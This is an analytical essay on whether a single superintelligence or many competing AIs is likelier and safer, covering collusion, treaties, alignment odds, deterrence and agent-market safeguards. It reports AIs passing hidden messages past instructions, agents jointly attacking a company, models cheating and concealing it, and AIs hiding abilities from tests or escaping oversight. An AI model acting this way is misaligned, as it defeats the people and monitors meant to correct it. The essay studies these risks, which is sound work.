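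Agents may also be able to communicate without people noticing. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI giving investment advice had unfavorable inside information about Microsoft. It had instructions not to reveal the information but was allowed to discuss the weather. When someone asked about Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI worked out the meaning. That would worry anyone hoping to use one AI to supervise another, but sending a secret message is much easier than proving that the message is honest.

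These experiments are weak evidence about mergers between superintelligences, because none of the models could inspect or rewrite its partner and they had almost nothing at stake. They do show that current models sometimes fail to reach fairly easy agreements and sometimes collude without being asked.

The clearest case outside such games came in July 2026, when about 700 of some 1,200 agents run by OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' ability to organise on that scale is alarming. But agents run by one developer in the same evaluation have little to bargain about, and they needn't worry that their partners serve a competing company. The attack is therefore evidence about the intermediate case of related agents, but it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's agents would make or keep a bargain with Google's.

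### Whether a treaty would amount to one AI

AIs could stay separate and still exclude people. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state took part. The same powers were at war with one another thirty years later, but their rivalry did little to protect the people whose land they had divided.

Foresight Institute is more hopeful about rivalry. It takes the US Constitution as a model, with many AIs holding each other in check and each too small to do without the others. This could work if people remained useful partners, or if breaking a rule that protects people made an AI's other agreements less secure. But the AIs might easily distinguish agreements with us from agreements among themselves, and so be able to break the former without weakening the latter. In his later post, Dai argued that AIs able to merge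 wouldn't need laws to keep the peace with one another, so we couldn't count on those laws to protect us.

If several AIs made a lasting treaty that covered everything important and left people out, their number would make little practical difference to us. A plan that relied on them to compete for our support or report one another's crimes would fail, just as it would against a single AI. When judging such plans, it is reasonable to treat the AIs bound by the treaty as a lone superintelligence.

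The two situations differ more before the treaty is complete. Several AIs need time to negotiate, and during that time people may still control some of them or have chips and factories that the AIs need. A treaty can also break down later because its members still exist and can change sides, whereas a full merger may leave no separate members to defect.

Suppose one of several AIs has only 5% of the bargaining power but cares above all that people keep the Earth. The Earth holds a tiny fraction of the resources in the reachable universe, so the other AIs could agree to this and give up very little. If there were only one AI and it didn't care about people, no other AI could bargain for them. Having more parties isn't always better, because an AI with cruel aims could bargain for those too. But if there will be several AIs, it is worth making sure before the bargaining starts that at least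 one powerful system cares about people, even if the others don't.

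## Whether one superintelligence would be safer than many

Whether a lone superintelligence is likely is a separate question from whether we should want one. It may be worth pursuing even if we will probably fail, or worth trying to prevent even if it is almost certain to come.

People who build AI don't always keep these questions apart. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one,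 to rule us all. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

It is hard to say whether one superintelligence would be better than many, because either arrangement could turn out well or badly. A kind and competent singleton would be better than a war among AIs, but a tyrant would be worse than a peaceful balance among them. We have to choose between one and many without knowing how either would turn out.

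### What one superintelligence could prevent

Bostrom thought the main benefit of a singleton would be its ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each does better by going ahead. One example is an arms race, which is expensive even when it doesn't end in war. Another is a race to settle space, which Hanson's modelling suggests would use up much of what the settlers were racing for. A singleton would avoid both kinds of race because it would have no rivals.

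A single superintelligence could also keep dangerous technologies away from most groups. Suppose a thousand groups could each build a weapon that would end civilisation, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of using it in any year. The chance that somebody uses one is about 10% in the first year and 63% over ten years. If a single authority could stop all but ten of the groups from building one, the ten-year risk would fall to about 1%.

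Bostrom also worried that competition might gradually eliminate things we value. If AIs that devote a tenth of their resources to art or friendship grow more slowly than AIs that devote nothing to them, the faster-growing AIs will eventually own nearly everything. He saw no firm reason to expect evolution to favour what is good, and he suggested that a singleton could change which traits succeed.

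These are large benefits, but they come from coordination, and a world government or a well-enforced treaty could provide many of them. They favor a lone superintelligence in particular only if nothing else could coordinate the world in time. They also depend on the singleton being good, as Bostrom acknowledged.

### Why division might be safer

When a state ruins its economy today, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to better-run countries. Bostrom noted that none of these remedies would be available under a bad singleton, because there would be nowhere else to go and nothing to compare it with. A good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger, but a bad one presumably wouldn't.

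In *Plural AI*, an interview with the publication Superalignment, Ramez Naam (2026) makes a fuller case for many AIs. Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction author born in Egypt under a dictatorship, regards concentrated power as the greatest risk from AI. He compares AI to the printing press rather than nuclear weapons, and recalls that Pope Alexander VI demanded full control of the presses in 1501 because they could spread evil books as well as useful ones. He argues that wide access to AI lets people secure their own systems, and he would like developers to use one another's AIs to check their own. He expects break-ins to get worse in the near term because attackers adapt quickly, but thinks software defenders have the advantage in the long run.

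His interviewers add that a sole controller is a single point of failure. With many different models, a flaw or blind spot in one needn't put everyone at risk.

In a separate essay, Naam says the burden of proof is on anyone who would give up a plural world. He argues that more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests mostly on thought experiments. But that history is less one-sided than he suggests. Stalin's famines show the danger of concentrated power, but both world wars began among states that no higher authority could restrain. We also can't learn from history how a plural world would cope with a technology that let a small group kill everyone, because no such technology has existed. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point by asking readers to imagine "a wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

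Naam says he would change his mind if he had good reason to believe that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. His disagreement with people who favour a singleton therefore seems to be more about facts than values. Christiano, for example, now puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Someone who agreed with Christiano would have to doubt that wide access is safe, but they could conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence yet instead of favouring a single one.

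### If one AI in ten is aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a thought experiment in favour of many AIs. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have roughly a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about 10% of them will very likely be aligned, by the law of large numbers, so people will almost certainly have some powerful advocates. They tentatively conclude that many AIs would be safer than one.

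This assumes that the AIs succeed or fail independently. If each of *n* independent AIs has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which rises quickly with *n*. But if every developer uses the same training method, and that method has a 10% chance of working, then either all the AIs are aligned or none is, and the chance stays at 10% however many there are. The middle column of this table assumes a 50% chance that the AIs all succeed or fail together and a 50% chance that they are independent.

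| Number of AIs | At least one aligned, if independent | If there is an even chance of a shared fate | If they certainly share a fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 55% | 10% |

The chance of getting at least one aligned AI therefore depends more on the number of different training methods than on the number of AIs. If five developers build fifty AIs, and each developer uses its own method that works or fails for all its models, the chance that at least one AI is aligned is 41%, the same as if each had built only one.

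Some evidence suggests that different AIs would fail in similar ways. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If the methods cause this, competing companies that use them should expect similar trouble. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of tests, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Wrong answers in a test aren't the same as wrong goals, so this is only a hint, but it looks very unlikely that failures would be fully independent.

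Even full independence helps only if a small aligned share is enough to protect people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a "critical mass" of aligned AIs without saying how large it has to be. Suppose there are a hundred independent AIs, each with a 10% chance of being aligned. If people need at least five aligned AIs, their chance of having enough is about 98%. If they need at least twenty, it is about 0.2%, far worse than the 10% they would have with a single AI, because the aligned share of a large independent group is unlikely to be far from 10%. If the hundred are instead either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance is 10% whether people need five or twenty.

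### Whether an aligned minority could protect people

Ten aligned AIs out of a hundred wouldn't necessarily hold a tenth of the power. They might hold more if people trusted them with better chips, or less if being careful slowed them down. Suppose they start with 10% of all power and double their power every fifteen months, while the others double theirs every year. After five years the aligned AIs have about 5% of the total, although their power has grown sixteenfold.

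What they could do with that share depends on the threat. A minority good at finding software flaws can publish fixes, and everyone who installs them is safer. It would have much more trouble protecting eight billion people from an engineered disease, because one successful release could be enough to start a pandemic.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. A minority of aligned AIs could likewise offer their support in exchange for people's safety, unless the other AIs agreed on a treaty without them.

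Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has a more demanding plan than relying on a minority of aligned AIs to hold out against stronger rivals. According to Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak wants people to keep control by monitoring AIs closely and making sure that aligned AIs stay ahead of misaligned ones, so that the misaligned ones never become capable enough to endanger the world. Zvi objects that even this plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

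War among the AIs could also kill people whom no AI had set out to harm. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity might become a "civilian casualty", and that frequent conflict could make it safer to gamble once on a single AI. Suppose people start out safe in a world of many AIs but face a 1% chance of destruction each year. It would take about 230 years for their chance of survival to fall below the 10% they would have with a single AI. If the annual risk were 10%, it would take about 22 years.

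The comparison changes if researchers get better at alignment. If a single AI had a 90% chance of being aligned, and an aligned one would keep people safe indefinitely, a world with many AIs and a 1% annual risk would become the more dangerous option within eleven years. So the case for many AIs is strongest when we are bad at alignment and our failures are independent. If we had nearly solved alignment, we would have less to fear from a single AI, or at least from its own goals.

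### Harm from competition itself

Some writers think a world with many powerful AIs could go badly wrong without a war or a takeover. In his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined companies adopting software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software gets good enough to replace the managers, then the engineers and the chief executives, and companies that keep people in charge fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from human businesses. For a while people enjoy very cheap goods. But regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and by the time everyone agrees something is wrong, the companies are too well defended and too important to shut down. Eventually they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

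No company in the story plans to kill anyone. Critch argued that replacing one of them with a more responsible company would change little, because another would take its place. Christiano replied that he saw this mainly as a failure of alignment. In his view, an aligned AI would warn a company's owners that the company's plans would ruin them, and would help them agree on rules with other owners. This is a strong reply if the owners can enforce such an agreement, but an aligned adviser to one company can't by itself stop the others from polluting.

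Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described a related danger in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution requires variation, a way to pass on traits, and differences in how well variants spread. AI development has all three, since developers try many designs, build on old models and copy whatever sells. Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armies to favour AIs that deceive people and gain power. Even a small advantage would be enough. If ruthless AIs start with a tenth of the market and their share grows 5% a month relative to that of scrupulous ones, they will hold half the market in just under four years.

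People do much of the selecting, though, just as they did when they bred wolves into mostly gentle dogs. Customers won't knowingly buy an AI that cheats them, and governments can ban one. But buyers can select only for what they can see. If Christiano is right that penalties sometimes teach models to hide their cheating, a market could reward AIs for seeming honest. Inspections and laws would help more than consumer choice because they can change which AIs are profitable to build.

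In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever tries to seize power. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies treat people well partly because they need workers and customers. If AIs do the work and the fighting, these reasons weaken. Economic power would then help shape laws and culture, so a loss of influence in one area would spread to others, and people might become unable to reverse it.

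One reply is that people would still own the AIs and could still vote. Norway's history suggests that this can work, because it was a well-established democracy before it became rich from oil and has remained one since. But many governments with oil money have been much less responsive to their citizens, and Norway's leaders still need Norwegians to run the country. Another reply is that aligned AIs could warn people while they still had the power to act. But a warning might not help a country that feared it would fall behind if it kept people in charge.

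A good singleton could stop all these processes, but a bad one could take people's power away much faster. The arguments support strong shared rules more clearly than they support a single AI. They also count against any case for having many AIs that relies on competition alone to keep people safe.

### Who would control a single AI

The 10% in the thought experiment refers to AIs that share humanity's values, but an AI could instead be aligned with a very small group. A lone superintelligence that obeyed one company or president would be a technical success, yet it could still give whoever controlled it the power of a dictator.

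Human rulers depend on willing helpers, as Bostrom points out. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and obedient AIs wouldn't refuse such an order. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn about AIs openly loyal to a leader, AIs with secret loyalties that inspectors miss, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

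Suppose a lone AI has an 80% chance of obeying its controllers, and the controllers have a 50% chance of using it for everyone's benefit. The chance of a good outcome is then 40%. Making the AI certain to obey would raise this only to 50%. Controllers with good intentions could also be wrong, and a lone superintelligence might make their mistakes permanent. Someone who had gained lasting control of the world in 1800 might have preserved slavery and thought it just.

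Having several controllers reduces the danger, as long as they don't collude. Bostrom suggested that a singleton set up in advance could share its benefits more fairly than one formed by whoever happened to win. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, favours something similar. In a CBS interview quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he said one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could. He preferred oversight or joint governance by several elected governments, but thought it would take years to arrange. A fast takeoff might not leave enough time to do so.

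### What developers say they want

In a statement on 30 November 2026, OpenAI rejected the idea of a race in which "one company should emerge as the sole winner". It called for competition among many companies and for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It said people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

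OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8, and a lower score is better. But two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they break into computers, especially if one has better tools, so OpenAI would also use other tests. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

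These omissions affect whether one AI ends up alone. If everyone obeys a limit, the leader has to wait there while its rivals catch up, which makes a lone superintelligence less likely. But a company that secretly ignores the limit moves further ahead while its rivals stay at it. A limit without inspections could therefore help produce the winner that OpenAI says it doesn't want.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the proposal. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes Anthropic as leading at the frontier. A company that is behind gains from a rule that stops the leader first. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", which shared rules would have reduced. This interest is a reason to judge the proposal by its details, though it doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

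Anthropic's incentives are different. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei was asking for a slower race while his company, Anthropic, was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays just as far ahead in time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, and warns that commercial pressure can also cause a race to the bottom. A race to the top would involve several careful competitors, but it requires Anthropic to stay near the front.

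Mills reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. An old company slide that emerged in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei strongly denies wanting this. In a reply that Zvi quotes, he calls turning governance over to AI "a terrible idea" and says he has also opposed AI companies usurping power. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, has also rejected a "handover" of society to AI. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, expects people to become "like pet Labradors", although he supports connecting human brains to computers so that people can keep up.

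Most of these statements are about whether people or AIs should be in charge, which is a separate question from how many AIs there should be. People could share control of a single AI, and they could also lose control to many AIs. Public denials are weak evidence too, because a company that hoped to rule the world would be very unlikely to say so.

Accepting limits while ahead would be better evidence. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei wants the American government to be able to halt development of models too powerful to contain easily. He also wants outside evaluators inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use its latest models to train new ones. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks, which he calls very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months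 apart. But a six-week delay is much easier to accept than a permanent limit, and it doesn't show what Anthropic or any other company would do with a lead large enough to let it rule the world.

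## Whether to plan around a lone superintelligence

People have to plan for AI before they know whether anyone will gain a lead large enough to rule the world. In those plans, they can treat a lone superintelligence as a forecast, a severe case that any plan should be able to handle, or a goal. An argument for treating it in one of these ways often gives little support for the others.

### Forecast, severe case and goal

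If planners treat a lone superintelligence as the default forecast, they design measures for that outcome and accept that those measures may do little in any other. This makes sense only if the outcome is likely. How terrible it would be doesn't affect how likely it is, so the relevant evidence is about how large leads get, how quickly rivals copy one another and whether AIs would merge.

A severe case can be worth planning for even if it is unlikely, just as engineers build sea walls for rare storms. Even a 5% chance of a hostile lone superintelligence would be reason enough to test plans against it. No plan could rescue people once such an AI had taken control, so the test is whether a plan would stop an AI from getting that far or make it more likely that the AI was safe. A plan that relied only on rival AIs to report one another's crimes would fail this test, though it might still be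 worth carrying out alongside measures that deal with a lone AI. Planners also need to test against other severe cases, such as a war among several AIs, because a plan that works for one AI may not work for many.

Anyone who makes a lone superintelligence the goal needs to show that it would be better than the realistic alternatives and that trying to build it would do more good than harm. Even a 90% chance that one AI will end up in control wouldn't show that anyone should help bring that about.

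Someone could also want one country or alliance to dominate AI without wanting a lone superintelligence. In January 2025, while arguing for export controls, Amodei wrote that if China couldn't get millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies might have the most powerful models, at least for a while. He called this a unipolar world, but it could still contain several competing American companies.

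### What the main proposals assume

Most proposals for making AI safe depend on some view of how many powerful AIs there will be, even if their supporters don't mention it.

| Proposal | What it assumes | If the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Align the first superintelligence | The first one decides what follows | Later AIs with other goals may undo the benefit |
| Race to build it first | The winner takes control | Haste adds risk, and the prize is only a larger share of the market |
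| Regulate a market of agents | No agent is strong enough to ignore the rules | The strongest agent breaks the rules or takes over their enforcement |
| Make countries more resilient | Competition continues after the first breakthrough | The winner may not allow any |
| Improve security and testing | Very little about the number of AIs | Both still help, though less against a superintelligence |

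To align a model, developers usually train it on judgements of its answers, test it for harmful behaviour and correct what they find. If the first superintelligence will take control, they may get only one attempt that matters. That is frightening, because developers have mostly learned from their mistakes. Researchers in 2015 could hardly have worked out how to make GPT-4 behave, since few expected a system like it. Developers found methods that worked fairly well by trying them on weaker models.

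If there are many AIs, a flawed one matters less because a better one may soon replace it, but a good alignment method helps only if competitors adopt it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that developers designed most current alignment methods for a single powerful system. Their own proposals for groups of agents still require each agent to be aligned, so research on aligning a single system is useful whether there is one AI or many, though it would be a mistake to stop once the first system is safe.

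Even if one AI will win and ours would be safer than its rivals, racing can lower the chance that the winner is safe. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each have a 50% chance of winning, and their AIs have a 60% and a 40% chance of being safe, respectively. The overall chance of a safe winner is 50%. If the careful developer races, its chance of winning rises to 70%, but the haste lowers its own AI's chance of being safe to 45% and its rival's to 30%. The chance of a safe winner then falls to about 41%. Racing could raise that chance if the loss of safety were smaller, so the common argument that one AI will win and it had better be ours also requires an estimate of that loss.

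Security and testing are easier to recommend without knowing whether a single superintelligence will stand alone. Limiting who can copy a model and monitoring the network around it make it harder for a reckless group to steal the model and for the model to escape. These measures also protect rival AIs from one another. Testers can try to get a model to break into computers or help design a disease, so the developer can add safeguards or withhold it. But testing one model at a time can miss what several could do together, and a superintelligence might recognise the tests and hide its abilities.

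Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prepare for advanced AI whatever course it takes, without trying to win the race or slow it. They recommend making the systems that AI depends on more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Another RAND paper argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could let countries or companies that lose the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later. That is plausible if competition continues after the sprint. But if the winner could disable everyone else, the losers' systems would have to keep working during the attack, and the ability to recover afterward would help little.

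### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of protection for a world in which AI agents do business with one another. A hospital that uses an agent to buy medicines shows how these layers might fit together.

Before it could trade, the agent would need a digital identity that nobody could forge, linked to its owner's legal identity. Any agents it created would carry the same link, so investigators could trace a harmful action to a person or company. The agent would also register its role as a buyer, which would let it search suppliers' catalogues but not patients' records. An automated contract would hold its payment until another AI had judged that the medicines met the hospital's conditions.

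For important jobs, the agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had cheated. Suppose cheating would earn the agent $10,000 and the overseer catches 20% of cheats. The bond must then exceed $50,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If a cleverer agent gets caught only 1% of the time, the bond must exceed $1 million. Bonds become less practical as agents get better at hiding what they do, and no bond would deter an agent that expected to take over the market.

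The market would run inside a partly closed environment. Agents would reach outside data through approved channels, and people would check actions with serious effects in the real world. Automatic circuit breakers would respond if transactions suddenly multiplied or one group began to seize the computing power. They might first raise that group's costs and, if the danger grew, pause all non-essential activity. The exact triggers would be secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a known limit. Agents would also be charged for harming shared resources. For example, an agent that filled a common database with material 95% identical to what it already held would pay a high fee.

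Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge some obvious difficulties. The market is valuable because agents can affect the outside world, but any means of doing so could also let them escape. People may be unable to check millions of actions, and a capable group of agents might manipulate the people who try. Safer agents may cost more to run, so less safe ones could undercut them unless customers pay extra for certified safety. The central directory and overseers are also an attractive target, because whoever captured them could turn the safeguards against everyone else.

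As this last problem shows, the rules depend heavily on there being many agents of limited power. Some of the rules would also help preserve that condition. Tomašev and colleagues want authorities to watch for any agent or group that accumulates too much computing power, and to tax or restrict it. Such limits might stop a network from turning into a lone superintelligence, but they would do nothing against one that already existed, and they wouldn't cover a secret project that never joined the market.

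### Choosing between two measures

Suppose there is enough money for one of two measures. Measure A reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, but only if one AI ends up alone. Measure B reduces it by 4 points in every case. If *p* is the chance that one AI ends up alone, A reduces the risk by 10*p* points on average, so A is better only if *p* is greater than 40%.

So A can be the better choice even if a lone AI is less likely than not. But the threshold moves if one measure is less tractable, meaning harder to carry out, or already has more money. People usually take the easiest opportunities first, so an extra dollar tends to do more in a neglected field. The table assumes that the benefit of new money falls in proportion to what a field has already received.

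| Change to the example | A is better if a lone AI is more likely than |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| A is half as likely to work as B | 80% |
| B is half as likely to work as A | 20% |
| A's field already has 1.5 times as much money | 60% |
| A's field already has five times as much money | A is never better |
| A adds 5 points of risk if several AIs remain | 60% |

If A's field has five times as much money, A reduces the risk by only 2 points even if a lone AI is certain. Tomašev and colleagues say that researchers have paid far less attention to general intelligence emerging from a group of agents than to a single system. If they are right, that favours B. But they are arguing for more work on their own subject, and a field can be small because nobody has found anything useful to do in it.

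The last row applies to measures such as racing, which could help if the winner takes control but do harm if nobody does. Judging such measures requires considering both cases.

We also need to be clear about which kind of lone AI a measure depends on. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one AI ends up alone: a 30% chance that the first system pulls away and a 20% chance that several AIs merge later. If A is to align the first system, it may help only in the 30%, and B is better. But if B relies on rival AIs checking one another, it may fail after a merger or a treaty, and so not help in every case.

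Funders can split their money between the two measures. If returns fall as a field grows, it is usually best to fund both until an extra dollar does as much good in one as in the other.

### Measures that pull in opposite directions

Some measures change how likely a lone superintelligence is, as well as how dangerous it would be. Offline copies of models, well-guarded data centres and secure software make it harder for any AI to disable its rivals, including a benevolent AI trying to disable a dangerous one. Many precautions against a hostile takeover therefore make a world of many AIs more likely, whether or not that world is safer.

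Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% with a lone AI and 30% with several, and better defences lower the chance of a lone AI from 50% to 30%. The overall risk then falls from 35% to 33%. If the two risks are reversed, so that several AIs are more dangerous than one, the same defences raise the overall risk from 35% to 37%. But defences should also make each outcome safer. If they cut the risk by 5 percentage points in both outcomes, the overall risk falls to 28% in the first case and 32% in the second, so they are worth having either way.

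Closer races have a similar double effect. They make a single winner less likely because the leader has less time to use its advantage, but they also leave everyone less time for safety. A developer in second place that thinks any single winner would be dangerous has a reason to race even if it can't win, because staying close could deny the leader a decisive advantage. Someone more worried about an accident would tell the same developer to slow down, though both might be trying to prevent the same hostile superintelligence.

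Security that protects a dangerous model from theft also keeps competitors from learning the leader's discoveries, which might otherwise help them catch up.

### Deterring a bid for sole control

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the possibility of one dominant AI seriously but reject a "monopoly strategy", in which one country tries to build superintelligence first and keep sole control of it. They expect rival countries to sabotage the project, since those rivals would face domination if it succeeded and perhaps extinction if its makers lost control.

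They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. But MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliating afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

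States would first spy on a worrying project. If the project continued, they could sabotage it secretly, then attack its computers openly, then bomb its data centres and finally threaten other targets. A state that knew this would have less reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and Khoja think these threats are believable because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

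Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend steps to make the standoff less dangerous. States should tell one another what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities and agree on inspections. They should also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals think they are preparing a bid for power. This last recommendation conflicts with ordinary security advice. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other private groups, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the projects.

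Deterrence needs a line that the other side can recognise. The suggested line is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs carry out AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives its author's views and not the institute's, argues that a foreign government would struggle to see when a project had crossed it. AI takes over research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps without ever giving its rivals a clear reason to attack. Inspections would help, but states are supposed to secure them by threatening attacks, and they can't make precise threats about something they can't yet see. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* also objects that MAIM lacks the clear red line that helps nuclear deterrence work.

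Poor information could lead a state to see a sprint to superintelligence where there is none, or to miss a real breakthrough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistaking this for a sprint to superintelligence. A state that watches chips and data centres could also miss a better algorithm, and DeepSeek's R1 reportedly surprised senior American officials in this way. A state that fears missing a breakthrough may attack on weak evidence, and its rival, expecting this, may attack first.

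Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. These are reasonable answers to the demand for an exact line, but they are less convincing about secret breakthroughs, because vague threats don't help a state that doesn't know its rival is ahead.

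It is unclear whether sabotage could stop a determined state. *Refining MAIM* points out that developers can often undo damage to a model by going back to the last good version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. If sabotage sets the leading project back three weeks every two months and the follower is unaffected, a three-month lead would disappear in about nine months. But if both sides sabotage each other and slow to two-thirds of their normal speed, the same lead grows to four and a half months. If the time needed for an attack stays the same, mutual sabotage could therefore make it easier for the leader to end up alone.

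A state may also have little to lose by trying to gain sole control. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a country ends up about as badly off if it stops its own project as if someone else destroys it. Suppose sabotage works 90% of the time, sole control is worth 100 to the state that gains it, and a failed attempt leaves the state 5 worse off than if it had never tried. Trying is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5, or 5.5, so the state goes ahead. It would be deterred only if a failed attempt left it more than about 11 worse off. Unless sabotage is almost certain to work, deterrence therefore needs further punishment, which makes a wider war more likely.

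Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop such a state. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and everyone else could take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. This is a more modest aim than preventing a lone superintelligence, but it could gain time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also accepts that deterrence could provide time for safety research, and notes that racing carries its own risk of war. It expects any standoff to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects harder to find and stop.

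*Refining MAIM* suggests drawing the line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Other countries can see factories and large data centres more easily than what a model is about to learn. An earlier line would delay some benefits of AI, but it seems the best answer to slow progress towards an invisible line. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rely instead on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. His approach avoids threats of preventive war, though countries would still need a way to check whether their rivals were keeping their promises.

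### What surveys and exercises can add

A survey could help planners estimate *p*, but forecasters are more often asked when AI will reach some level of ability than how many systems will hold power afterwards. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett came closer to the second question in a survey published in 2021. They contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have caused it.

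In one scenario, a single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly became capable of dominating the world. Others included AIs that gradually gained influence, wars that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse of AI. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most weren't very confident in their answers.

We can't use these answers directly as *p*. Someone might think a lone superintelligence is very likely but would probably be friendly, and so give it a small share of the catastrophes. The survey also predates ChatGPT. People who work on AI safety may also worry more about hostile AI than other experts do.

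In tabletop exercises, people play governments and companies making decisions as AI advances. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games of one such exercise, *Intelligence Rising*, played over four years. They emphasised how destabilising races were and how much international cooperation mattered. MIRI's essay reports that in two exercises, one based on *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both kept developing AI, but more slowly. The essay's author had never seen sabotage stop development, though he calls this a limited sample.

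The games are some evidence about how people behave under pressure, but much weaker evidence about who would win, because the designers or referees decide how fast AI improves and whether an attack succeeds. If the rules make it easy to steal models, for example, few games will end with one AI far ahead.

A more useful survey would ask separately how likely the first system is to get far ahead of the others, how likely several AIs are to merge, and how likely they are to remain rivals. It should also specify whether a million copies of one model count as one AI. If a survey asked only whether one AI will dominate, two experts could both answer "40%" and have good reason to choose different measures.
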